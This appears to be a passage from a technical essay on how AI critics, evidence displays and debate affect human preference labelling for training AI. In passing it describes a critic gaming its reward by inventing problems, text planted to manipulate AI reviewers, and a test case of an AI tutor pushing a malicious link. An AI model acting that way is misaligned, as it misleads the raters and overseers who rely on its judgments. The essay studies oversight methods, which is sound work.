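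$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

A false alarm that flips a correct preference label does about as much harm as a true comment that corrects a wrong one does good. If the benefit $S$ and the harm $F$ are both 10, and checking a comment counts as a loss of 2, the comment needs to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth showing. If the rater can easily disprove a false alarm by running the code, $F$ falls to nearly zero and about 20% is enough. So a critic for short Python functions can reasonably report faults it is less sure of than a critic for medical advice can.

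Trębacz and colleagues chose high precision and accepted a modest loss of recall, because programmers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They also warn against using one model both to score code automatically during training and to review it for people, because over-sensitivity that is acceptable in an automatic scorer can make people stop trusting a reviewer.

### People and critic together

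McAleese's team tested whether people could remove the invented problems. They gave contractors a review form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments and let them edit it. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

The joint reviews were much more complete than reviews people wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than people's. CriticGPT alone could not match this result by changing its search setting, because it made more spurious claims at the same level of completeness. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred the joint reviews to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons. People contributed mainly by deleting bad comments, so they probably rarely pointed out a flaw that CriticGPT had missed.

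These experiments measured how well people wrote reviews. In another experiment, closer to labelling, the team ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a rater had already called flawless. When the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the response with the critique on screen, and in 24% of these cases reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The difference between the two figures doesn't exactly measure the critique's effect, because the 24% covers only responses in which CriticGPT had named a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted false or trivial objections.

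An experiment in the paper's appendix directly tested choices within a pair. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a competition programming problem passed the tests, when one passed and one failed, and they could not run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version without the search, and the team had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but only one critique for each solution. Still, the result shows that a critic can find more bugs than people do on one set of tasks and fail to improve people's choices on another.

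### What newer critics show

CriticGPT read a single answer and could not run it, but Trębacz's team built a reviewer that can explore the whole codebase and run programs. A GPT-5 model with these abilities caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one without them, and dedicated training improved it further. In OpenAI's own work, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure only roughly measures precision, because people sometimes act on a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

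Training a critic to reach the right conclusion doesn't ensure that its reasons are right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was highest when the score matched an expert's. They noticed that the critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score but listing problems that did not exist. They therefore used experts' ratings of critiques to train a second model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. The critic's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the second model's rating, so inventing problems could reduce the reward to zero.

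With this change, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second model also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the critic learning what that model rewards. But because accuracy did not change, someone who looked only at the scores would not have noticed that the critiques had been worse before. *To Err Is Human*, a 2025 project that searched published AI papers for mistakes, divides the work similarly, with one model listing errors and a second removing false positives.

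Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a critic rarely objects. Before it received a reward for accurate critiques, the model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) correctly passed 98.8% of right answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. About 27% of the answers were wrong, so it was right about 75% of the time overall. Changing the reward for each kind of correct judgment can shift this balance. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gave a critic a reward of 0.8 for recognising a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognising a right one. The answers it then passed were more often right, but it also rejected more right answers.

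Other researchers reward a critic when its critique leads a model to a better revised answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compared this method with training on critiques that a language model had preferred. The second method produced critiques that were thorough but often vague and occasionally wrong. *Critique-RL* (2025) checked 600 critiques that had led to a successful correction and found that 96.2% had judged the original answer correctly. The sample left out every critique that failed to help, so that figure doesn't measure the critic's precision.

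Length complicates comparisons between newer critics. The average output of one model in *RefCritic* (2025) grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) during training, and the model also became good at locating errors. But *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that a model judging critiques tended to score longer ones higher. A company that has one model grade another's critiques may therefore be measuring their length.

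When the flaws in a solution are already known, researchers can check a critic's reasons as well as its verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language, with notes by experts or reviewers on what was wrong. For each of 191 graduate-level science questions, they had experts prepare a correct solution and a deceptive one with a known first error. They then tested whether models recognised each solution as correct or flawed, and separately whether the models named the right error.

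| Model | Flawed solutions recognised | Correct solutions recognised | Right error named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 55.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 65.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 54.2% | 31.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked nearly every flawed solution as flawed but identified the right error in only about half of them. It also rejected 62% of the correct solutions, so a rater reading its critiques would have seen objections to most solutions, including correct ones. The grading is imperfect because another model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Even when a model received both solutions with labels showing which was flawed, its description of the first error matched the experts' only 73.8% of the time.

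The models in the table are much weaker than those of late 2026, and several of the datasets were already too easy in 2025. On hard medical questions, o3-mini identified the error in 66.2% of flawed answers, compared with 34.4% for a single clinician. On Lojban grammar, people still did much better than models. These datasets remain useful for their scoring method, which counts a detection only when the critic identifies the actual flaw.

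In one of the programming tests, the models had to explain what was wrong with arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for a wrong reason. The best model succeeded 23.6% of the time and human programmers 26.4%, although Recchia and colleagues note that people may reasonably disagree about such errors. A critique that favours the better response for a false reason, the hardest case for a rater, would be similarly hard to catch and would count as a success in accuracy figures.

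### When one response receives more criticism

A critic that reports only real faults can still distort preference labels if it reports a larger share of one response's faults than the other's. Suppose both median functions now return the right answer and keep the list in order, and each has four minor faults. The critique lists three of A's faults and one of B's. If raters would otherwise split evenly, and each fault they read about lowers a response's Bradley–Terry score by 0.4, B ends up 0.8 ahead and wins 69% of the labels. Checking the critique's statements wouldn't help raters correct this, because they are all true.

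People seem to correct poorly for what they haven't been shown. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) gave some participants the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many people who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident and generally less accurate than participants who had read both sides. The task had a known answer and did not involve AI, but a rater who reads criticism of only one response is in a similar position.

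People's accuracy can also vary with which details an explanation mentions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, with an explanation that pointed to certain word choices. On AI-written texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation focused on features typical of AI writing and 37.3% when it focused on features typical of human writing. The researchers did not isolate the cause of this association. A critic must make a similar choice about what to mention when both responses have more features than its critique can cover.

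Criticism can also be unequal when the prompt is unbiased. Saunders's team found that summaries by larger models were harder to criticise, and Trębacz's reviewer found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in code from its own underlying model. Suppose a critic finds 80% of the faults in model X's responses and 60% of those in model Y's, and each response in a pair has one equally serious fault. If detections are independent, the critic names only X's fault in $0.8 \times 0.4 = 32\%$ of such pairs and only Y's in $0.6 \times 0.2 = 12\%$. This favours model Y because its faults are harder to find, and the error does not average out over many labels.

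The effect is probably largest when the responses are nearly equal. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had language models score responses separately and also choose between them. The average difference in scores was only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of ten, depending on the model, yet the models still picked winners, and the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison. The study tested AI judges, but a human rater who has to choose between two similar responses may base the choice on whatever fault the critique mentions.

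### A procedure for balancing and checking critiques

Giving both responses the same number of criticisms would also distort the comparison, in a different way. If B destroys the order of the user's list and A only lacks comments, a balanced critique should be harsher on B. The company needs to apply the same effort and standards to both responses, even if one then receives more criticism.

1. The company lists the criteria from the user's request before running the critic. For the median function these include returning the median and leaving the list in time order.
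2. It runs the critic on each response with the same instructions, number of samples and length setting. The prompt asks for faults and not for an overall winner, like one used with AI judges in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).
3. For every fault found in one response, it asks whether the other has the same fault. If A fails on an empty list, the critic tests B on one too. *CriterAlign* (2026) uses a related method for judging code, comparing both responses directly under each criterion and allowing "tie" and "insufficient" evidence as answers.
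4. A second model, or a program where possible, tries to confirm each fault. The company deletes faults that fail this check and applies the same minimum severity to both responses.
5. It repeats the process with the responses in the opposite order and investigates any fault that appears in only one run.

The third step does the most to prevent unequal criticism, because it checks both responses for any fault the critic noticed in either. It can't help with a fault that the critic misses in both. It also adds cost, so a company might reserve it for pairs that unaided raters find close.

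Checking the critic requires responses with known flaws and others that experts consider sound. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which inserted errors into machine-learning manuscripts, argues that deliberate errors give clearer targets than retraction notices, which are often vague. It also found that text designed to manipulate AI reviewers often succeeded, so the test set should include a few responses with instructions aimed at the critic. The test set should also contain natural errors, given what CriticGPT learned to leave out.

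Suppose the company tests 100 responses with one planted fault each and 100 sound ones. The critic finds 70 of the planted faults, so its recall is 70%. It writes 250 comments, and experts confirm 200 of them, so its precision is 80%. The experts should not know which response a comment would favour. They also need to mark true but trivial comments separately, or a critic could reach high precision by listing spelling mistakes. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$. Here it is about 75%. In the paper's tests, this number tracked human-based scores better than a single GPT-4 rating did, but a company adjusting a critic needs to see $P$ and $R$ separately.

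The company then breaks down both measures by the model that wrote the response, by length and by type of task. If two models each wrote 50 of the flawed responses, and the critic catches 40 of one model's faults and 30 of the other's, its recall is 80% and 60%. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the company would need more examples before relying on it. A more direct test is to plant the same fault in both responses of a pair and count how often the critic names it in only one. If the critic misses the fault equally often in both models' responses, the labels become noisier, but if it misses the fault mostly in one model's responses, the critiques are favouring that model.

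## Choosing what the rater sees: evidence, reasoning or a verdict

Once a critic has passed these tests, the company has to decide how much of its output to show the rater. For the median function, it could show a summary of how the two responses differ. It could show only evidence, meaning quoted source material, such as the line in Python's documentation about `sort()` reordering a list in place. It could add the assistant's reasoning that a reordered list would spoil the user's plot, its verdict that A is better, or a confidence score of 80%.

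Each addition saves the rater some work, but also makes it easier to accept the assistant's conclusion without checking it. The most detailed comparison of these displays comes from fact-checking, where raters judged whether single sentences were accurate rather than choosing between responses, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

### Nine displays on one fact-checking task

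For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority view became the reference label. The team also trained a fact-checking assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out short quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

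In a first wave of experiments, people recruited online checked all the sentences without the assistant, though they could search the web. The raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant only 60.5%. Using the raters' labels for those 280 sentences and the assistant's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

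The main results concern these 280 sentences because they are the ones a company would still want people to judge. On the other 1,638, the assistant was right about 92% of the time. The restriction also affects which display looks best, because the assistant is wrong on two in five of these sentences, which gives raters many chances to accept a wrong answer. The 89.3% is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

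In the second wave, each group of raters worked either without help or with one of nine displays. Eight displays showed different parts of the assistant's output, and the ninth showed two fact-checks arguing for opposite conclusions. All nine carried a warning that the information could be misleading. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for the two most informative displays. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the assistant's overall verdict, even where the display left it out.

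| Display | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence with search results | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% doesn't appear in the paper's text, but it follows from the other figures in that row. One caption gives the unaided average as 69.3%, but the 67.3% in the main text fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

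Evidence with search results helped raters when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but raters did about 16 points worse when it was wrong, which erased most of the gain.

Evidence was the only display that raised overall accuracy significantly, but the result is not strong ($p = 0.023$). If none of the nine displays had any effect, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one $p$-value that small. Evidence was also not significantly better overall than the full output. The over-reliance on the full output is much better supported ($p < 0.001$), so the case for avoiding that display is stronger than the case for expecting a six-point gain from evidence.

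The other displays suggest which parts did the harm. A verdict alone lowered accuracy on the assistant's mistakes, but not significantly. A verdict with a confidence score lowered it significantly, even though the scores on these sentences were all about 62% or lower and raters had been told to read them as the chance that the assistant was right. Reasoning without a verdict did no significant harm. These differences are small, and at least one of the non-significant drops only narrowly missed significance. Search results alone, without the selected quotations, barely changed accuracy (68.7%). Raters could already search the web, so the assistant probably helped by finding the relevant sentences.

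Paying for accuracy did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. In a further test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% with the bonus, up from 61.4% without it. Raters who saw the full output still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. With the bonus, evidence also no longer had a clear advantage, as raters scored 72.4% with it and 68.9% without help. A company whose raters are already careful may therefore gain less from showing them evidence, and it would pay for more of their time because every display slowed the task.

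To test the whole system, Jain's team showed raters the evidence, collected more ratings per sentence and took the majority vote. Combining these labels with the assistant's confident verdicts gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone, or about 69 fewer wrong labels over 1,918 sentences. The gain was not due to evidence alone, because voting helped and some raters had practised in the earlier experiments. In a third wave, with more practised raters, evidence no longer gave a significant advantage.

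### Explanations against source passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) found the same trade-off in an earlier experiment with a weaker model. Its 80 participants judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, or an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict.

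Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Participants took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was right, it raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 79% for passages. When it was wrong, accuracy was only 35%, while on the same claims participants scored 54% with passages and 49% with nothing to read.

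The break-even calculation used earlier for critiques also works for choosing between two displays. Let $p$ be the share of claims on which the assistant is right. Explanations gain eight points over passages on those claims and lose 19 points on the rest, so they give higher accuracy only when

$$p > \frac{19}{19 + 8} \approx 0.70$$

Explanations did slightly better because ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. By the same calculation, evidence and the full output would do equally well in Jain's fact-checks if the assistant were right about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, so evidence did better there. The two thresholds come from different tasks and may not hold elsewhere, but they explain why explanations were about as good as sources in one study and evidence did better in the other.

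Showing the verdict therefore makes sense only within a fairly narrow range of assistant accuracy. If the assistant is often wrong, raters are better off with evidence alone. If it is nearly always right, the company may get more accurate labels by using its verdicts directly, as Jain's team did with the confident verdicts.

Showing the source passages next to the explanation didn't work well in Si and colleagues' study. Participants who saw both scored 87% when the explanation was right and 43% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they did worse than participants who saw only the passages. They also took slightly longer than that group, so showing both would lose the time saved by using explanations alone.

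In Si's study, plain passages raised accuracy by 14 points, while in Jain's, plain search results had almost no effect. This is probably because Jain's unaided participants could look things up, while Si's had only the claim and were mostly guessing. Raters who compare chatbot responses at work can usually open a browser, so a company should expect a result closer to Jain's.

### Why a fluent rationale wins agreement

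A rationale can persuade a rater without containing anything that would reveal a mistake. In the sample output that Jain's team published, the assistant checks the claim that strawberries provide a significant portion of the recommended daily vitamin C. It reasons that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. These figures come from real sources, but one of the quotations further down gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams for fresh strawberries. The verdict may still be right, but a rater would learn that the sources disagree only by reading the quotations, which give both figures for strawberries.

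A rater who can't see the sources can check an explanation against general knowledge or look for contradictions within it. In Si's study, people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled as false a claim about where a judge died and was buried, but gave details that matched the claim. Participants could catch that without knowing anything about the judge, but this check doesn't work on an explanation that is wrong but consistent. Many participants who accepted wrong explanations either found them convincing, particularly when the explanations quoted the passages, or said they knew too little about the topic to disagree.

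Better writing makes a flawed critique more misleading if it removes contradictions but leaves the factual errors. A critique that misdescribes `sorted()` in clear, confident prose gives the rater fewer reasons to doubt it than a muddled one does. The clearer critique is easier to check only if it also names the line of code and a test that the rater can run.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how much explanations add when raters already have the AI's verdict and confidence score. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each had a chance to correct the other. For the reviews, the AI's explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. For the admission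 questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

Seeing only the AI's verdict and confidence score raised people's accuracy on the beer reviews from 82% to 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and harm roughly cancelled out. On the reviews, explanations written by a person helped no more than the AI's, which suggests that poor wording was not the problem.

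People still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with human-written explanations that sometimes covered both possible answers, compared with 57% when they saw only the verdict and confidence score. A company that asks raters which display they find most helpful could therefore choose one that doesn't improve the labels.

The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by about 5% on the reviews it got wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot these mistakes on their own and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also found out after every item whether their answer was correct, which raters seldom learn when they compare chatbot responses. So explanations may do little harm when errors are obvious and feedback is quick, conditions that preference labelling often lacks.

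Bansal and colleagues always showed a verdict with their explanations, so they could not tell whether people would do better with the supporting material alone. The two fact-checking studies tested this directly. They support the earlier finding that explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers, but also show that AI can help raters by finding sources without telling them what to conclude.

### When accurate quotations mislead

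Evidence shown without a verdict still isn't neutral, because someone or something has to choose what to quote, and a rater can't weigh a source that never appears. In Si's study, the ten passages contained every sentence needed to settle the claim in 81.5% of cases. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time when the passages were complete and 67.6% when something was missing. Participants who read the incomplete passages were also less accurate in those cases. Some of those claims may have been harder, but readers had no sign that the passages were incomplete.

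The quotations in Jain's study also depended on the hidden verdict. For each sentence, the team displayed quotations from a run that had reached the most common verdict. If that verdict was wrong, the run might have favoured quotations that supported it. Raters nevertheless did no worse with evidence on these sentences, so many of the quotations were probably fair or even supported the correct answer. The team sorted the sentences by whether the verdict was correct but did not check whether the quotations were misleading. The 64.0% therefore doesn't show how well raters would do with quotations that clearly favoured the wrong answer.

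For the median function, the assistant could show the error message A gives for an empty list but leave out the printout showing that B reordered the readings. A rater who checks the material will find nothing false in it, as with one-sided criticism.

The company can reduce this risk by collecting the same evidence for both responses, just as it checks both for any fault the critic finds in one. For factual questions, the assistant can search separately for sources that support and contradict each response, and link to each page so raters can read quotations in context. The planted errors described earlier should also include some accurate but one-sided quotations.

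### Two candidate answers or several smaller questions

An assistant can offer several possible answers or divide the question into parts instead of giving one verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, compared these two methods on questions with known answers. The types of question included graduate-level science, long stories, web searches and conversations in which an AI system might be acting deceptively. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues offered help only on questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, had little confidence, and their main comparison covers 122 of those questions.

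One group of raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for unaided raters and 37.7% for the model alone. On the 46 questions the model got right, the two suggestions raised raters' accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from questions where raters could adopt the model's correct answer.

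Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but on questions the model got wrong, these raters did no worse on average than people working alone. Many of the questions were so hard that raters who followed a wrong suggestion would have answered wrongly without it.

People did over-rely on the suggestions for some questions. In the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, there were 15 that the unaided majority got right but the assisted majority got wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. Some required an understanding of humour, such as choosing a caption for a cartoon. Others were tedious logic problems that a patient person could solve, but a suggested answer offered a way to skip the work. The suggestions were most useful for long stories, because they gave readers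 something specific to look for and confirm in the text.

A company that takes majority votes would have gained much less from the two suggestions. They raised majority-vote accuracy from 35.2% to 38.5%, a gain of 3.3 points instead of 9.9. Voting added almost seven points for unaided raters but almost nothing for assisted ones, which could be because raters who saw the same suggestions made the same mistakes. Only 46 people took part in this version of the task, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

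Another group saw each question divided into smaller ones, on average about nine, with the model's proposed answers. They had to answer the ones the model was unsure about and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined these answers into a final one. This method was right only 26.3% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters. It did better on web-search questions, where the parts were separate facts that people could look up. Majority-vote accuracy on these rose from 45% to 55%, although there were only 20 of them.

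On the 17 questions about deception, the final answer was wrong every time. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about the tutor's behaviour. People could have answered all ten correctly without affecting the judgment about deception. Shi's later, larger study got better results from smaller questions with a different model, so the results probably depend heavily on how well the model divides the task.

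The same failure could easily occur with preference labels. A checklist for the median function might include questions about whether each response returns the right number, handles an empty list and includes clear comments. If it has no question about the order of the user's list, raters who complete it carefully will still prefer B. A person who compared the checklist with the user's request before raters saw it would catch this omission.

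Xu's team also tried to repeat Jain's method of sending only uncertain items to people, but it barely improved accuracy. Across 952 test questions, the best combination of model and people was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. There were few questions that unaided people got right and the model got wrong (8.9%), and the model's confidence often failed to identify them. On the deception tasks, confidence did no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Before a company uses confidence scores to decide which pairs need a human label, it has to check them separately on each type of task.

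### Applying the results to preference pairs

Evidence should carry over best to pairs where the choice depends on a fact that raters may not know. A line from Python's documentation, or a printout of the list before and after the function runs, would help the rater who didn't know that `sort()` changes the original. It would do little for the rater who knew this but cared more about presentation. Reasoning might change that rater's mind by connecting the reordered list to the plot, but it could also push raters towards the assistant's priorities when the user's request doesn't settle which quality matters more.

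The effect of a verdict also depends on who reads it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined people reviewing AI-suggested labels in a task with objective answers. Those with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of the AI's errors. Those with negative attitudes changed more labels that were already right, but were more accurate overall. More than half of the participants skipped the attitude survey, so the pattern may not hold for all of them. Still, a verdict could affect two groups of raters differently even if both see the same pairs.

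Of these displays, a neutral summary has the least evidence to support it. Jain ran the closest test, showing quotations and reasoning without a verdict. This helped when the assistant was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. But the reasoning there was an argument about whether a claim was true, while a neutral summary would only describe how two responses differ. The Saunders and Shi studies tested how critiques and candidate answers affect preference labels, but neither found a clear gain from model-written help.

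A reasonable starting point is to show raters evidence for both responses and hide the verdict. The company should still record the verdict and confidence score for every pair for its trials. The table lists recommendations for each display, based mostly on results from tasks with a right answer.

| Display | When to use it | Main risk | Tests on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The responses are long and raters may miss how they differ | It leaves out the difference that should decide the choice | **Lacking** |
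| Evidence | A fact that raters can check would settle the choice | The selection is incomplete or favours one response | **Lacking** |
| Critique | Raters have the time and skill to confirm each fault | A false or minor fault decides the choice | Few, with no clear gain from model-written critiques |
| Confidence score | The company needs to choose which pairs to send to raters, and has checked the score on that type of task | Next to a verdict, even a low score may not stop raters from following it | **Lacking** |
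| Verdict | The company wants to measure reliance, or the assistant is right often enough to pass the break-even point | Raters follow it when it is wrong, especially if reasoning accompanies it | **Lacking** for a verdict alone; inconclusive for candidate answers with rationales |

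## Showing arguments for both responses

If a company hides the assistant's verdict and reasoning, it also loses their benefit when they are right. In an alternative that researchers call debate, one assistant argues that Response A is better, another argues for Response B, and the rater decides. In the simplest version, each assistant writes one argument without seeing the other's. In longer versions, they answer each other over several rounds, and the rater may ask questions in between. The two assistants are usually copies of the same model with opposite instructions.

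For the median function, B's assistant might claim that neither function changes the user's list and that only B handles an empty list. A's assistant can reply with a printout showing the readings reordered. A rater who had read only the case for B might have believed the first claim.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this idea in 2018. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that training assistants to win debates should discourage them from making claims that an opponent can refute. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which depends on the rater. A rater who can run the code can easily refute a false claim about `sorted()`, but one who can't will see two confident explanations that contradict each other.

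In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measure persuasiveness with a formula of the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so the rater's chance of choosing correctly depends on how much more persuasive the case for the right answer is. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 2 gives an 88% chance of choosing correctly, and no lead gives 50%. If the wrong answer is easier to defend to this rater, debate misleads more often than it helps. Better arguments on both sides therefore help only if they strengthen the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one.

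### Debates with the source text available

The main experiments with people used questions with a known answer, not preference labels. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, professional writers argued for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a rater chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

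The 194 raters had 90 seconds with the story, enough to search it but not to read it through. With the story alone, they chose the right answer 62.5 to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72.3 and 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well did not help, with accuracy between 67.7 and 71.7%. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the raters said they had ignored the arguments because they mistrusted them.

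Each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so no one had pointed out the errors in the wrong argument. The researchers tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired writers to rebut each argument, selected the more accurate half of a group of raters, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Raters could decline to answer. Those who saw the quotations without arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the arguments and rebuttals helped.

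### Debates with the source text hidden

Michael's team used similar stories and never let the raters read them. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. Raters could ask questions and chose when to stop.

The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, whom they told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The adviser could write twice as much as each debater, so raters saw about the same amount of text per round in both conditions. Raters were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser ($p = 0.04$). Debates also took fewer rounds, an average of 2.7 compared with 4.0. The researchers added the single-adviser condition partway through the project, so the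 participants differed somewhat between the two conditions.

Debate lost its advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 made the arguments. Raters were right in 78% of debates and 80% of single-adviser sessions. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. It was also less effective than human advisers at defending wrong answers. Raters were right 87% of the time when a single GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human adviser did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, raters were right 74% of the time.

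Khan's team got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, by generating 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Twenty-one raters answered 47 questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after hearing from one adviser, who again defended the wrong answer half the time. Raters who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions.

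Letting raters ask questions during the debate made no difference to accuracy. After a debate, 67% of raters' mistakes happened because the assistant defending the right answer had picked poor quotations. With a single adviser, 74% of mistakes happened because raters couldn't get the adviser to reveal the passage that would have proved it wrong. An opponent helps because it can read the story and has a reason to quote that passage.

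### Why the hidden text matters

Raters who can't read the story start close to guessing, so even a few genuine quotations from the debaters can help them a lot. Khan's comparison with unaided raters therefore combines the effect of hearing both sides with the effect of seeing parts of the story for the first time. Parrish's raters could already search the story, and the comparison group had the same quotations, so the arguments were the only thing added.

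Khan's team separated the effects of quotations and arguments in a test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments. The arguments made it easier to defend the wrong answer. The test did not use human judges, but its result is consistent with Parrish's finding that people did best with quotations alone.

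Hiding the text can't fully explain why the results differ. Michael's and Khan's raters had more practice and time than Parrish's first group, and GPT-4's debates did no better than a single adviser even though the text was hidden. Khan's team also expects debate to work much worse without verified quotations, because an assistant defending the wrong answer could invent a story that fits it.

A rater comparing the two median functions can read and run both, so this task is closer to Parrish's experiments. Comparing two summaries of a 300-page contract is closer to Michael's and Khan's, because the rater has no time to read the contract. Debate is more likely to help with the summaries, provided the assistants quote the contract and a program checks the quotations.

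Letting the two sides reply to each other may improve a judge's accuracy less than the reasoning behind debate implies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with showing the judge, a language model, two advisers who each defended one answer and never responded to each other. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time after debates and 82.2% after hearing the two advisers. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. With only one adviser, the judge was right on 73.5% of easy questions and 56.7% of hard ones, so most of debate's gain over a single adviser came from hearing both sides.

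### Raters who already have an opinion

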